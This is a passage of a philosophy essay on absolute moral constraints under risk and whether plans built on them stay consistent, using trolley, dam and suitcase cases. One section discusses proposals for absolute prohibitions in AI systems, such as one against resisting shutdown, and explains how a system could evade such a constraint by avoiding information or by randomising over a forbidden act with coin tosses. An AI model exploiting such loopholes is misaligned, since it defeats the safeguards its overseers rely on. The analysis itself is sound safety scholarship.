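Strict lexical priority requires the official to keep the limit, however many passengers would benefit from raising it. Lee-Stronach instead lets the official ignore a possibility if it is much less probable than the most probable alternative, for example if the odds are below 1 to 99. The official can then ignore the 0.1% chance, so raising the limit has an expected safety value of 0. Keeping it has an expected safety value of −0.9, so the official raises it.

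The cut-off varies between situations. The official should use whichever one would, as a general policy, give the best results for safety. Officials with limited time may protect pedestrians better by ignoring far-fetched dangers than by investigating them all. This is a better reason for a threshold than the wish to avoid extreme conclusions. But as Lee-Stronach acknowledges, this reason depends on human limitations. An agent that could handle tiny probabilities accurately would have no reason to ignore them, so it would return to strict lexical priority.

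Lee-Stronach offers this solution for decisions made at a single time, and it doesn't help the keeper with her gate. In advance, the least probable possibility is a flood in which the man drowns. Its odds are about 1 to 163 against the most probable one, a winter without a flood, so she ignores it and plans to open the gate. Once the flood comes, the odds that he drowns are 30 to 70, and she can no longer ignore that possibility.

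Martin Smith instead measures risk by how abnormal the circumstances would have to be for the bad outcome to happen. A fatal accident on a careful drive to the shop would require something that calls for an explanation, such as a brake failure. On this measure, risks do not add up across acts. If a drowning in any given month would require an abnormal event, then so would a drowning at any point in the year. The ten releases together are no riskier than the most dangerous one, so the keeper can approve of each release and also of the series.

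The drawback is that she must also approve of a thousand releases. If each had a 0.6% chance of drowning someone, the chance of at least one death would be about 99.8%. The measure can also forbid an extremely improbable risk. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, no ticket would be an abnormal winner, so she could not ignore the chance that one particular ticket wins and triggers a death.

Abnormality doesn't solve the problem of the gate either. Suppose a flood would be abnormal, but it would be normal for the man to drown if she opened the gate during one. In advance, his drowning requires an abnormal event, so the plan to open the gate in a flood seems safe enough. Once the flood has begun, nothing else abnormal has to happen for him to drown, so she must refuse to open the gate.

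### Rounding the risk

Some researchers want to give AI systems absolute constraints, which need a rule for handling risk just as people's do. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington 2023) argues that an AI system that concludes it should kill millions of people is far more likely to have the wrong goals than to be right, so an absolute prohibition would be a useful safeguard. Similar prohibitions could stop a system from resisting shutdown or from trying disastrous acts to learn from them.

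In Barrington's model, every outcome has a value and a separate "deontic weight", which measures how seriously the system violates its duties in that outcome. The system calculates the expected deontic weight of each option and rounds it to the nearest multiple of some number. It chooses the option with the best rounded weight and breaks ties by unrounded expected value. Suppose killing one person has a weight of −100 and the system rounds to the nearest 10. A 3% risk of killing someone has an expected weight of −3, which rounds to 0, so a large enough benefit can justify it. A 30% risk has an expected weight of −30, and no benefit can justify it if a safe option is available.

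This improves on ignoring every improbable outcome, because a small chance of killing a billion people still has an enormous expected weight. Killing also counts against an option's value, so when two options' weights round to the same number, the system ranks the safer one higher, all else being equal. When every option is dangerous, a tiny difference in risk usually doesn't determine the choice, although it would under strict lexical priority.

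But the model fails the test of foreseen learning. Ronnie, who has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives, is pointing a revolver at Amber. Exactly one of its hundred chambers is loaded. If the first chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will kill Amber but prevent many other deaths. Otherwise, it will only frighten her.

| | First chamber loaded (1%) | Another chamber loaded (99%) |
|---|---|---|
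| Pull the trigger | Ronnie kills Amber | Amber is frightened |
| Don't pull | Many others die | Nothing happens |

The 1% risk rounds to zero, so if enough lives are at stake, Ronnie ought to pull the trigger. Yet he ought not to pull it if he knows which chamber is loaded. If it is the first, he would certainly kill Amber, and if it is another, he would frighten her for nothing. So he would rather not check the revolver first, even if he could.

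Barrington defends this result. When Ronnie is uncertain, the risk is too small for his duty to apply, but there is still a chance of saving many lives. If he knew that he would kill Amber, the duty would apply, and if he knew that he wouldn't, there would be no chance of saving those lives. This explains the rule's verdicts, but it also shows how an AI system could get around its constraint. By not checking, the system could perform an act that it would reject after checking. Independence excludes this kind of gamble, because the benefit comes only if Ronnie kills Amber.

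A system could also get around its constraint by tossing coins. Barrington raises this problem for an earlier model, which first rules out any act with too high an expected violation and then maximises expected value among the rest. Suppose 99 of the revolver's 100 chambers are loaded. Pulling the trigger is forbidden, but the agent could toss five coins and pull the trigger only if all five land heads. The risk of killing someone is then 99% divided by 32, or about 3%, which the later model would also round to zero. If all five coins land heads, the risk is 99% again and the agent must refuse to fire. Barrington thinks it is hard to justify letting an agent randomise over a forbidden act, but doubts that any absolutist can avoid it.

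In the later paper, Barrington suggests rounding more finely after an AI system has taken some risk, to prevent it from dividing a killing that is certain into many acts that each carry a small risk. This amounts to a risk budget, so it has the same problem of whether to measure a risk from the start or when the system acts.

Barrington also answers the argument that advanced AI systems will learn to maximise expected utility because they would otherwise suffer avoidable losses. Developers could punish a system for taking an unacceptable risk even when things turn out well, for example if it prescribes a headache pill with a 50% chance of killing the patient and the patient survives. Or they could train one part of the system to seek reward and another to veto dangerous acts. A system trained either way would lose reward by giving up its constraint. The constraint may therefore last, but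 the system's plans could still be inconsistent.

### Comparing the chances of harm and benefit

Tarsney's argument from stochastic dominance fits the requirements of independence better than a fixed threshold does, although Tarsney presents it as a defence of thresholds. In the earlier example, a person may have promised to help a friend paint her house but would rather go to the game. Tarsney treats keeping a promise as the best outcome and breaking one as the worst. If there was no promise, going to the game is better than painting.

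Let p be the probability that there was a promise. Painting leads to the best outcome with probability p and to a dull afternoon otherwise. The game leads to the worst outcome with probability p and to an enjoyable afternoon otherwise. Painting stochastically dominates the game if it is at least as likely as the game to lead to something as good as an enjoyable afternoon. This is true when p is at least 1 − p, which means p must be at least 50%.

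The threshold changes if the game might be disappointing. Suppose the home team has a one-in-three chance of losing, which would make the game worse than painting. Tarsney calculates that painting then dominates when the probability of a promise is at least 40%. At 40%, going to the game has a 40% chance of breaking a promise and a 40% chance of being enjoyable without breaking one. In both versions, the agent must refuse when the chance of a violation is at least as large as the chance of the benefit without one. This rule depends on the ratio of r to b, as independence requires.

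Suppose that if the keeper opens her gate in a flood, there is a 60% chance that the man drowns, and that sparing him counts as fulfilling a duty. The chances of harm and benefit from opening the gate are then 60% and 40% in a flood, and 1.2% and 0.8% in advance. Keeping the gate shut dominates opening it at both times, so she never plans to open it. With a fixed threshold of 50%, she would have planned to open the gate, accepting the 1.2% risk, and then refused to open it in a flood, when the risk was 60%.

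However, stochastic dominance leaves many choices open. With the original 30% risk, neither opening the gate nor keeping it shut dominates the other. If the keeper has no further principle, her preferences are incomplete, like Abraham's. She may install the gate intending to open it, and may later leave it shut, wasting $50,000. Her values permit this loss but don't require it, so she can prevent it by following a rule that takes into account the plans she has rejected.

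Tarsney presents dominance only as a minimum requirement that stricter principles can add to, and notes that the threshold can come close to zero if the agent is also very uncertain about how good everything else will be.

For series of acts, Tarsney relies instead on the idea that duties apply to one choice at a time. A series then has no risk of its own, and is permitted if each choice in it is permitted. The verdicts on a plan and its steps then agree, but only because this approach ignores how the risks add up. It stops the argument about the thousand risky acts at the sixth case, where a single choice carries all the risk, as with the bullet that can only hit both skiers or neither. Tarsney accepts this as the least implausible place to stop.

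### A ceiling on lesser goods

In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019), Lazar and Lee-Stronach defend another solution, which uses ordinary expected utility theory. The agent gives each violation a finite negative utility and caps the total worth of all lesser goods at a smaller amount. Suppose lesser goods are worth at most 100 in total and each violation is worth −1,000. An act that is certain to violate the absolute value then has a utility of at most −900, however much good it does, so the agent refuses it. But enough lesser goods can justify a risk of violation of up to 10%.

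In the gate example, suppose saving the crops is worth the full 100 and keeping the gate shut is worth 0. The keeper then has the strongest possible reason to open the gate.

| When she decides | Risk of drowning the man | Expected utility of opening the gate |
|---|---|---|
| During the flood | 30% | 100 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −200 |
| In advance, with a 2% chance of a flood | 0.6% | 0.02 × (−200) = −4 |

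She refuses both times, even before counting the cost of the gate, so she never buys a gate she won't use. If the man's risk in a flood were only 4%, opening the gate would be worth 60 during the flood and 1.2 in advance. She would then install the gate if it were cheap enough, and open it when the flood came. The chance of a flood changes the size of the expected utility of opening the gate, but not whether it is positive.

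The test of foreseen learning is no harder to pass. Suppose the 4% risk arises because there is a 10% chance that the man is at home and, if he is, a 40% chance that he drowns. If the keeper finds out that he is at home, opening the gate is worth 100 − 400 = −300, so she keeps it shut. If he is away, opening it is worth 100, so she opens it. She can plan for both answers, and unlike Ronnie she has a reason to find out, because this plan is worth 90 during a flood, compared with 60 if she doesn't check.

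Barrington argues that no absolutist could refuse to shoot in Ronnie's position without treating similar cases differently. Suppose the many deaths would occur if chamber 67 was loaded instead of the first chamber. Barrington thinks it would then be right to pull the trigger, because the risk of killing Amber is only 1%. The probabilities are the same in both versions, so it is hard to see why Ronnie should shoot in one and not the other. An agent with a ceiling treats the two versions alike by refusing in both. It doesn't accept a 1% risk merely because the risk is small. Pulling the trigger has a 1% chance of losing 1,000 and a 1% chance of gaining at most 100, which is a bad gamble even if the gain depends on a different chamber from the loss.

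The ceiling also limits a series of acts. Suppose the lesser goods from the keeper's first release are worth 8, and each further release is worth 8% less than the one before. The risk of drowning someone adds an expected loss of 0.6% of 1,000, or 6, each time. The first four releases are worth about 8, 7.4, 6.8 and 6.2, and the fifth is worth only 5.7. She therefore plans four releases and makes all four. If she forgot the past and valued every release at 8, she would make all ten. The ten would bring goods worth about 57 but an expected loss of 60, so she would have done better to release nothing.

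More generally, she can never approve of a plan with more than 0.1 expected violations for the sake of lesser goods, since their total value can't exceed 100. For a single agent, at least, this answers the worry that someone who accepts small risks will eventually sacrifice the absolute value for trivial benefits. It also means that the thousand risky acts in Tarsney's argument become unacceptable at the third case, if saving lives counts as a lesser good, because their ten expected killings have a disvalue of 10,000. Two people may therefore have to act differently in the same situation because of what they have done before, as with a risk budget.

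### What a ceiling gives up

Lee-Stronach gives an example in which a donor's best choice depends on whether past benefits count. Saving a life is worth 10, and curing headaches is worth less than 10 in total, however many are cured. The donor has $1,000 to give. One charity would cure ten thousand headaches, worth about 5, and another has a 1% chance of saving a life, worth 0.1. The donor cures the headaches and then receives another $1,000. If the earlier cures count, ten thousand more are worth only about 0.001, so the donor should now try to save a life. If they don't count, the donor should cure headaches again.

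If past cures don't count toward the ceiling, the donor could increase the value of the first gift by paying it in instalments, because each instalment would start again far below the ceiling. That is absurd, since the total number of cures would be the same. If past cures do count, we have to decide whose. If everyone's count, the value of curing a headache today depends on how many headaches people have cured throughout history.

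Lee-Stronach answers that past benefits should count only while the same people's claims compete for help, and that headaches have a ceiling only when they compete with something as serious as a life. This explains the donor's choice, but it may bring back the problem with plans. Suppose a thousand cures would come close to the ceiling. While a life is at stake, the donor prefers a thousand certain cures to a 20% chance of ten thousand. Once the donor can no longer save that life, the ceiling disappears, and the gamble is better because it yields two thousand cures on average. A donor who had planned to take the certain cures would now choose the gamble. To keep its plans consistent, an agent needs a ceiling that stays in place when options disappear.

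A ceiling is also hard to justify. Relieving one person's headache doesn't seem to matter any less when other people have been relieved of theirs. Lee-Stronach appeals to the idea, which Kant and Frances Kamm share in different forms, that doing good has full moral worth only if one does no wrong. Someone who tortures a child to make others happy can't claim credit for their happiness.

That idea supports the certainty test but not a ceiling on goods that come without wrongdoing. Suppose lesser goods are worthless when they come with a violation, but their value has no ceiling otherwise. Then an act with a 99% chance of a violation would have an expected loss of 990, and a 1% chance of goods worth 100,000 would justify it. To forbid large risks as well as certain violations, the ceiling must also apply when no violation occurs.

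Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn, in *Absolutism and its Limits*, argue against bounded values too, though they consider them more promising than infinite ones. In Barrington's adaptation of one of their cases, Gary runs a charity and will save 5 million lives by going to work. He can take an ordinary car, or pay a dollar more for a car that removes carbon from the air and so saves one additional life. Suppose killing someone is worth −10 million, saving one life is worth 1 million, and a dollar is worth 1. To ensure that no number of lives saved can justify a killing, Gary caps the total value of saving lives at 5 million. The first life uses up 1 million, which leaves an average of 0.8 for each of the other 4,999,999. The additional life is worth even less, so on these values Gary should not pay the extra dollar to save it.

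The same thing happens with only one absolute value. If lesser goods are already worth 99 out of a possible 100, further improvements can add at most 1, so nothing could justify a risk of violation above 0.1%. The better things already are, the closer the agent comes to strict lexical priority. Raising the ceiling would leave more room for improvement, but the agent would then also accept greater risks of a violation.

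Under these utilities, the keeper should also minimise violations. Two violations are worth −2,000 and one is worth −1,000, so she should drown one person today if that is the only way to avoid drowning two next year. The ceiling keeps lesser goods from outweighing a violation, but avoiding a larger number of violations can still outweigh one.

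## What if a value may not be sacrificed even to protect itself?

A ceiling on lesser goods lets the dam keeper drown one person today to avoid drowning two next year. A constraint forbids this, because it prohibits killing even to prevent more killings. If killing is so bad, it seems strange to refuse to reduce the number of killings. Philosophers call this puzzle the paradox of deontology, after the family of moral theories that include constraints. Constraints also cause trouble for plans, because an agent's verdict on a killing can depend on how far off it is and what she knows about the victim.

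### Killing one person to stop yourself killing five

A common answer to the paradox is that constraints are relative to the agent. Each of us has a reason not to kill, not a reason to minimise killings in general, so you may not kill one person to prevent someone else from killing five. Christa Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, points out that this gives you no guidance when all the killings would be your own. Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, discusses an example from Frances Kamm in which you have planted a bomb that will kill five people and now regret it. You can save them only by shooting a sixth person and placing the body over the bomb. If you should minimise your own killings, you should shoot.

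Ulrike Heuer accepts that conclusion, but Bruns (2021), in *The Paradox of Deontology*, describes hers as a minority position. Johnson avoids it by making constraints relative to time as well as to the agent. On this view, you must not kill at any given moment, even to prevent yourself from killing at other times. Johnson argues that every reason for making constraints relative to the agent is also a reason for making them relative to time. Steuwer disagrees, arguing that we are equally responsible for every part of our lives, and that two moments in one life are not separate in the morally important way that two people are.

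Can someone who accepts a time-relative constraint favour a killing in advance and then have to refuse it? Suppose you can buy a rifle on Monday, your only chance to shoot the sixth person is on Tuesday, and the bomb will explode on Wednesday. You won't kill anyone on Monday whatever you plan, so a constraint on what you do that day doesn't settle whether to plan the shooting.

On Monday, if you also want to have killed as few people as possible, you favour the shooting and buy the rifle. On Tuesday, the shooting would be a killing in the present, so the constraint now takes priority and you must refuse. You have wasted your money, like the dam keeper with her unused gate, although only the date has changed. Your plan fails for the same reason as an impatient person's plan to save: your priorities depend on how close events are in time. If you foresaw this on Monday, you would not buy the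 rifle, but you might pay for a drug that would remove your scruples on Tuesday.

You can avoid the conflict by ruling out, on Monday, any plan that includes an act you would be forbidden to perform when the time came. You then reject the shooting on both days. So a time-relative constraint makes plans inconsistent only if you also want to minimise your killings while they are still in the future. A defender of constraints can easily give up that wish, since it is odd to plan something you already know will be wrong.

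*A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations* (Côté 2021) uses consistency to support the opposite view, that you have a duty to violate a smaller number of rights if you would otherwise later violate a larger number that are at least as stringent. But consistency alone can't establish this duty, because someone who rejects the shooting on both Monday and Tuesday is consistent, as is someone who plans it on Monday and carries it out on Tuesday. The argument also needs a reason to care about how many rights you will have violated.

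Steuwer reaches Johnson's verdict about the bomb without making constraints relative to time. A woman who has stabbed a man may then sit beside him, wondering whether to give first aid. The stabbing is over, so if she does nothing now, she is letting him die, just as a stranger sitting next to her would be. In the same way, once you have planted the bomb, your choice is between killing one person and letting five die. The constraint forbids the killing on both Monday and Tuesday. This works less neatly if you have not yet done anything to endanger the five, but then you can usually just refrain from killing them.

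Bruns follows Kamm in basing constraints on the status of the victim instead. If nobody may kill A even to save B and C, all three are more inviolable than they would be if such killing were permitted. A person's status does not depend on the date or on who is holding the rifle, so this view also implies the same verdict on both days. Its defenders have to explain why people's status should matter more than what happens to them, when respecting that status means more of them die.

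### Three people in suitcases

It is easier to see why you may not sacrifice someone when the sacrifice is plainly bad for that person. Kowalczyk (2022), in *People in Suitcases*, considers killings that are in everyone's interest as far as anyone can tell beforehand. Three people, A, B and C, are inside three suitcases. A runaway trolley is heading for two of the suitcases, and the third is on a footbridge above the track. If you push a lever, the third suitcase will fall onto the track and stop the trolley. The person inside it will die, and the other two will live. There are two versions of the case:

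- Opaque Footbridge: someone has just shuffled the suitcases, so nobody knows who is in which.
- Transparent Footbridge: everyone knows who is in which suitcase, and A is on the footbridge.

In the opaque version, pushing the lever lowers each person's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3. This is in everyone's interest, provided that dying as a human brake is no worse than dying under the trolley. In the transparent version, pushing the lever is in B's and C's interest but means certain death for A.

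According to what Kowalczyk calls ex-ante deontology, you should push in the opaque version but not in the transparent one. This view lifts the constraint when a harm is in everyone's interest ex ante, meaning before anyone knows how things will turn out. It fits Robert Nozick's well-known explanation that constraints "reflect the fact of our separate existences", since the victim of a sacrifice gets nothing that makes up for it. In the opaque version, by contrast, pushing gives everyone a better chance of survival.

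| View | Opaque Footbridge | Transparent Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Permissivism (there are no constraints) | Push | Push |
| Ex-ante deontology | Push | Don't push |
| Ex-post deontology | Don't push | Don't push |
| Caspar Hare | Push | Either |
| Kieran Setiya | Either | Don't push |

Hare and Setiya both appeal to incommensurable reasons, but in different versions of the case. In *Should We Wish Well to All?*, Hare (2016) argues that you should do what is best in expectation for everybody, so you should push in the opaque version. In the transparent version, he argues, knowing more about the people and their richly detailed lives makes your reasons for and against pushing incommensurable. He suggests breaking the tie with a policy of not intervening. Setiya objects that the choice would be no different if the three people were perfect duplicates, or if you had only just met them.

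Setiya thinks you must not push in the transparent version. He also thinks that if you had to push in the opaque version, you would have to push in the transparent one too, so in the opaque version you may do either. He takes the reasons there to be incommensurable because it is hard to weigh a person's interest in surviving against their autonomy. Kowalczyk replies that the choice would seem no different if the three people were children too young to have autonomy.

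### Starting to push and then stopping

In Case One, Kowalczyk adds a second decision to the opaque version. It is noon, and the trolley will arrive at 13:15. The lever is so rusty that to move it, you must start pushing now and continue until the trolley arrives. You can also walk away now. By 13:00, everyone will have peeked out, and you will know who is where. If you stop pushing then, the person on the footbridge will see you and be mildly traumatised by the narrow escape.

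| Plan | Person on the footbridge | Two people on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Walk away at noon | Lives | Die |
| Push until the trolley arrives | Dies | Live |
| Push, then stop at 13:00 | Lives, with mild trauma | Die |

A naive ex-ante deontologist, who follows whichever plan looks best now, starts pushing at noon because it is in everyone's interest. At 13:00 she sees that A, say, is on the footbridge. Pushing is no longer in A's interest, so she must stop, having traumatised A and saved nobody. Kowalczyk argues that this is immoral as well as irrational, because it breaks a principle we can call "no pointless harm", which forbids a course of action if another available course is certain to have the same outcome except that someone is better off.

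Like Joe with his ten cities, this agent is certain to abandon her plan, whoever turns out to be on the footbridge. Her view fails the test of foreseen learning because she approves of pushing at noon even though she knows she will reject it whatever she sees.

Hare's and Setiya's views can both lead to the pointless trauma, but neither makes it unavoidable. Someone who follows Hare must push at noon and may stop at 13:00, so they could avoid the trauma by continuing to push. Someone who follows Setiya may push at noon but must then stop at 13:00, so they could avoid it by walking away at noon. Kowalczyk thinks it is bad enough that the views permit this harm.

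Rules for incomplete preferences can help here, though they work differently for the two views. Hare's follower could adopt a rule never to take an option worse than one she has turned down. Stopping is worse than walking away at noon, so the rule requires her to keep pushing. It turns a permission to kill someone she can see into a duty, much as it commits Abraham to the sacrifice. Setiya's follower can't use this rule because she has a duty to stop, so she has to look ahead and not start.

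### Acting early to avoid finding out

A sophisticated ex-ante deontologist, who takes her later choices into account, also does well in Case One. She knows she would stop at 13:00. Pushing at noon would therefore leave everyone with a 2/3 risk of death and a 1/3 chance of mild trauma, so she walks away.

Case Two is designed to defeat her. The lever now works smoothly, and you can't leave before 13:00. You can push at noon, or wait and decide at 13:00, when you will know who is where. Pushing at noon rather than at 13:00 will make the two survivors listen to the dying person's screams for an extra hour, which will mildly traumatise them.

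At noon, the best plan for everyone is to wait and then push. But the sophisticated agent knows that she won't push at 13:00, because by then it will be against the interest of the person on the footbridge. So if she waits, each of the three has a 2/3 risk of death. Pushing now halves that risk and leaves the survivors only mildly traumatised, which is a better prospect for all three, so she pushes now. The outcome is the same as if she had waited and then pushed, except that two people are traumatised.

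Like Doris, who was ready to pay the engineer to keep quiet, she prefers not to know, but here the two survivors suffer for it.

She might reply that waiting and then pushing was never available to her, since she would have refused at 13:00. Kowalczyk answers that nothing outside her prevented it. Another objection is that she should not act at noon on information that will soon be out of date. But the problem remains if a chance mechanism shuffles the suitcases between noon and 13:00, so that at noon there is no fact about who will be on the footbridge.

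Sophisticated versions of the other two views do little better. Suppose a follower of Hare settles incommensurable choices by tossing a coin. If she waits, there is an even chance that she will push at 13:00, so each person's risk of death is the average of 1/3 and 2/3, or 1/2. Pushing at noon lowers that risk to 1/3 but causes some mild trauma, so she should push at noon. A follower of Setiya knows that she would not push at 13:00. Her choice at noon then closely resembles the one in Opaque Footbridge, so she is permitted to push and thereby cause the pointless trauma.

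Hare has a partial defence, which fits the two-box puzzle in *Take the sugar*. Knowing more can make previously comparable options incommensurable, so you need not follow the advice your better-informed self would give. Kowalczyk accepts that this may justify ignoring such advice, but not that it justifies deliberately avoiding the information.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) gives further examples in *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*. If you are about to see who is in the suitcase, ex-ante deontology gives you a strong reason to put out your own eyes first. Suppose instead that there are no suitcases, and you know which six people are at the scene but not which of them is on the bridge. You could run up with your eyes shut and push that person off to save the other five. This would be in everyone's interest given what you know, but it is hard to believe that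 shutting your eyes makes the killing permissible.

It is also unclear how much you have to know. Hare imagines seeing a red, fleshy ear through a crack in the suitcase. You could go on to learn the person's height or childhood nickname, but no particular fact seems to mark the point where you know who is inside. If one did, learning a single trivial detail could change your duty to push into a duty not to.

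### Carrying out the plan

A resolute ex-ante deontologist does what was in everyone's interest at noon. In Case Two she waits, sees that A is on the footbridge, and pushes. In Case One she starts pushing and doesn't stop. She never harms anyone pointlessly, and she has no reason to avoid information.

Judith Jarvis Thomson defended a view like this in 1990. She held that you may not normally kill one person to save others, but made an exception when two conditions hold. First, it must once have been in the interest of every member of a group that one of them, whoever it turned out to be, would later be killed. Second, nothing can have changed since then except that we now know who that person is. This exception doesn't apply to Transparent Footbridge, where pushing was never in everyone's interest.

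The trouble is that the agent's duty then depends on the past, perhaps the distant past. Suppose that in 1990 you foresaw that in 2020 you would be standing at the lever, with A, B and C in the suitcases. If you did not foresee who would be on the footbridge, you should push in 2020, because pushing was in everyone's interest in 1990. If you did foresee it, you should not push. Kowalczyk finds it hard to believe that what you foresaw could matter thirty years later. It is also unclear how far back we should look.

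The resolute view also undermines the judgements that make constraints attractive. Most people are confident that you may not throw a bystander in front of a trolley to save two others. If the view is right, they should not be so sure, because there may have been an earlier time when it was in everyone's interest for you to do so. Bentham's Bulldog goes further, arguing that you would improve everyone's chances of survival if you committed now to always choosing the fewest deaths, even when this meant killing. The resolute view therefore seems to recommend giving up constraints altogether.

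A resolute agent could say that only plans she adopted bind her. What she foresaw in 1990 then makes no difference unless she also formed a plan. But it seems self-absorbed for her to tell A that he must die because she made up her mind an hour ago. Bentham's Bulldog imagines that you have forgotten whether you made such a commitment, but know that the victim's death will be painful if you did and painless if you didn't. On her view, you should push only if the death will be painful, even though the painless killing would save the same people and be better for the victim.

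### The Timer Case

Ex-post deontologists avoid all these difficulties by never pushing, even when nobody knows who is in which suitcase. Hare argues against them by breaking up one choice that affects a group into several choices that each affect one person. A second track runs next to the first, with its own trolley, footbridge and three suitcases full of sand. Three buttons each move one person to the matching suitcase by the second track. Pressing any button also drops the suitcase from the second footbridge, which stops the second trolley.

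Someone who stays by the first track dies unless they are on the footbridge, so their risk is 2/3. Someone who moves dies only if they are on the footbridge, so their risk is 1/3. Each button therefore helps one person and affects nobody else, and Hare concludes that you should press all three. But pressing all three has the same result as pushing the lever in Opaque Footbridge.

Kowalczyk finds a gap in this argument. Suppose you know that if you press A's button you will press the others too, and that otherwise you will press none. The first press then determines what happens to all three people, and an ex-post deontologist can refuse to make it. The Timer Case closes this gap. A timer controls who moves, and you have four chances to stop it. Stopping it at noon leaves whoever survives mildly traumatised.

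| When you stop the timer | Who moves | Chance that you kill someone | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Nobody (the survivor is traumatised) | 0 | 2 |
| 12:30 | A, B and C | 1 | 1 |
| 13:00 | A and B | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| 13:30 | A | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| Never | Nobody | 0 | 2 |

The argument has five premises:

1. Never push: you must not kill one person to save two, even if this is in everyone's interest beforehand.
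2. Equivalence: moving all three people is morally like pushing the lever in Opaque Footbridge, and moving nobody is like leaving the lever alone.
3. One-person benefit: if a choice affects only one person, you must choose the option with the best prospect for that person.
4. Foresight: if you have acted permissibly so far, you expect to act permissibly in future.
5. No pointless harm: you may not follow a course of action if another available course is certain to have the same outcome except that someone is better off.

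Suppose you have reached 13:30. Stopping the timer moves A, which lowers A's risk from 2/3 to 1/3 and affects nobody else, so by the third premise you must stop it. At 13:00 you foresee this, so you are choosing between moving both A and B and moving only A. The choice affects only B, who is better off if you stop the timer, so you must stop it. At 12:30 the same reasoning applies to C, so you must stop the timer and move all three.

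So at noon you know that if you wait, you will stop the timer at 12:30. You are choosing between moving everyone and moving nobody. This affects all three people, so the principle of one-person benefit does not apply. By the first two premises, you must not move everyone, so you stop the timer at once. Two people die and the survivor is traumatised. If you had never stopped the timer, the same two people would have died, but the survivor would not have been traumatised. This violates the fifth premise.

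This argument has the same structure as the money pump in which Alex pays a dollar to keep his own computer. Moving A is better than moving nobody, moving A and B is better than moving only A, and moving all three is better than moving A and B, yet moving nobody is better than moving all three. The premise of foresight is modest because it doesn't assume that you will act well after you have done something wrong.

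Sophisticated choice doesn't help an ex-post deontologist, because looking ahead leads her to stop the timer at noon. A resolute ex-post deontologist can avoid the trauma only by violating the principle of one-person benefit at some point. For example, if she resolves to stop the timer at 13:00, she has to let it run past 12:30, although stopping it then would help C and affect nobody else.

### The same problem without uncertainty

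A defender of constraints might give up on acting in everyone's interest under uncertainty, but still permit a killing when everyone knows that it is better for someone and worse for nobody. The Shuffle Case is a problem even for this view. Two of the three people are on the track, and everyone can see who is on the footbridge. A is there first, then B, then C, then briefly A again. During each of the first three turns, you can leave, which stops the shuffling, or wait half an hour and drop whoever is on the footbridge onto the track. If you leave at the very start, A will be mildly traumatised.

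If you do nothing throughout, B and C die. Dropping C during C's turn would be better, because C dies anyway and B lives. But leaving during C's turn would be better than dropping C, because you would let A and B die rather than kill anyone. Dropping B during B's turn would be better than that, because B dies anyway and A lives. The same reasoning continues back to the start, where leaving at once is better than dropping A. If you look ahead, you therefore leave at once. B and C die and A is traumatised, whereas doing nothing would have led to the same deaths without the trauma.

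Kowalczyk concludes that there are no constraints against doing or intending harm, and that we should accept permissivism, which favors pushing in both versions of the footbridge case. This isn't quite consequentialism, since it could still permit doing less than the best. Kowalczyk thinks the common charge against consequentialists, that they fail to take individuals seriously, fits deontologists better, because they sometimes refuse to do what is best for every individual.

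### How a defender of constraints can reply

Richard Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, defend preferences that could make the resolute view more attractive. Suppose Robbie and Bobbie have equal claims to something that only one of them can have. Many people would rather toss a coin than give it straight to Bobbie, even though they don't care which of them gets it. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that people can reasonably value chances for their own sake, and that this need not make their plans inconsistent. If the coin favours Bobbie, they have no reason to toss it again, because Robbie has had his chance.

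Someone who pushes in Case Two could similarly tell A that he had the same chance of surviving as the others. The past then matters morally whether or not the agent had made up her mind. This may also answer the objection about 1990, because Bradley and Stefánsson use "chance" to mean objective probability. It would matter whether there was a real lottery, not what you foresaw. But a fair lottery is easier to justify when the loser only misses out on a benefit, as Robbie does, than when the loser is killed, as A is.

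An ex-post deontologist can also appeal to objective chance to deny that pushing is in everyone's interest. In Opaque Footbridge, the suitcases are already in place, so the person on the footbridge is in fact safe unless you push the lever, even though nobody knows who it is. On the theory of risk Steuwer defends, only objective risk can weaken a person's complaint, so everyone's ignorance does not weaken this person's complaint against being killed. The same reply works for the Timer Case as described, because stopping the timer at 13:30 is in A's interest only if A is not on the footbridge. The reply fails if a chance mechanism assigns the places after you have decided, because A's objective risk of death then falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

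The most direct reply is to reject the principle of one-person benefit. Suppose an agent gives lexical priority to minimising the chance that she kills someone. That chance is zero only if she stops the timer at noon or never stops it. Never stopping it avoids the trauma, so she lets the timer run and never has a reason to change her mind. The Timer Case therefore shows that someone who refuses to push can't accept one-person benefit together with the other premises, but her plans can still be consistent if she rejects it.

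Kowalczyk calls the rejection of one-person benefit "causal fetishism". If you refuse to kill A in Transparent Footbridge, you can say that you are refusing for A's sake. You can't say this at 13:30 in the Timer Case, when stopping the timer would double A's chance of survival. Rejecting one-person benefit also seems to rule out ordinary medicine, where a surgeon may perform an operation that has a one-in-three chance of killing a patient who would otherwise have a two-in-three chance of dying.

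Bentham's Bulldog gives a medical example with more people. Ten patients are in a coma, and nine of them have a fatal disease, but nobody knows which nine. A medicine would cure those nine but kill the one without the disease. It seems that a doctor should give it to all ten, but an ex-post deontologist can't justify this just by saying it is in everyone's interest. She can instead say that the tenth patient's death does nothing to save the others, whereas the person on the footbridge saves two people by stopping the trolley. Many philosophers think it is worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect.

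This distinction gives her a less extreme reply to the Timer Case. If only A moves and A is on the second footbridge, his death saves only two suitcases of sand. It is an unlucky side effect of an attempt to help him, like a death in surgery. She can therefore stop the timer at 13:30 for A's sake. But if A and B both move and one of them is on the footbridge, that person's body saves the other. The chance that she kills someone as a means is therefore 2/3 if A and B move, and it is certain if all three move.

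So if her constraint covers only killing as a means, her best plan is to wait until 13:30 and then move A. She can carry out this plan without changing her mind or traumatising anyone. But she accepts one-person benefit for A and rejects it for B. B could object that moving him as well would have halved his risk of death without increasing A's.

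## Do people who hold such values change their plans?

The dam keeper and the doctor apply their rules exactly, which real people may not do. Psychologists and economists have studied people who say they would never trade away a certain value. They have tested what those people accept when the harm is unlikely, when the question is asked in a different form, and when a decision may never take effect. Probability matters for plans because a harm that is unlikely when someone makes a plan may be nearly certain when they carry it out.

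### Values that people say they will not trade

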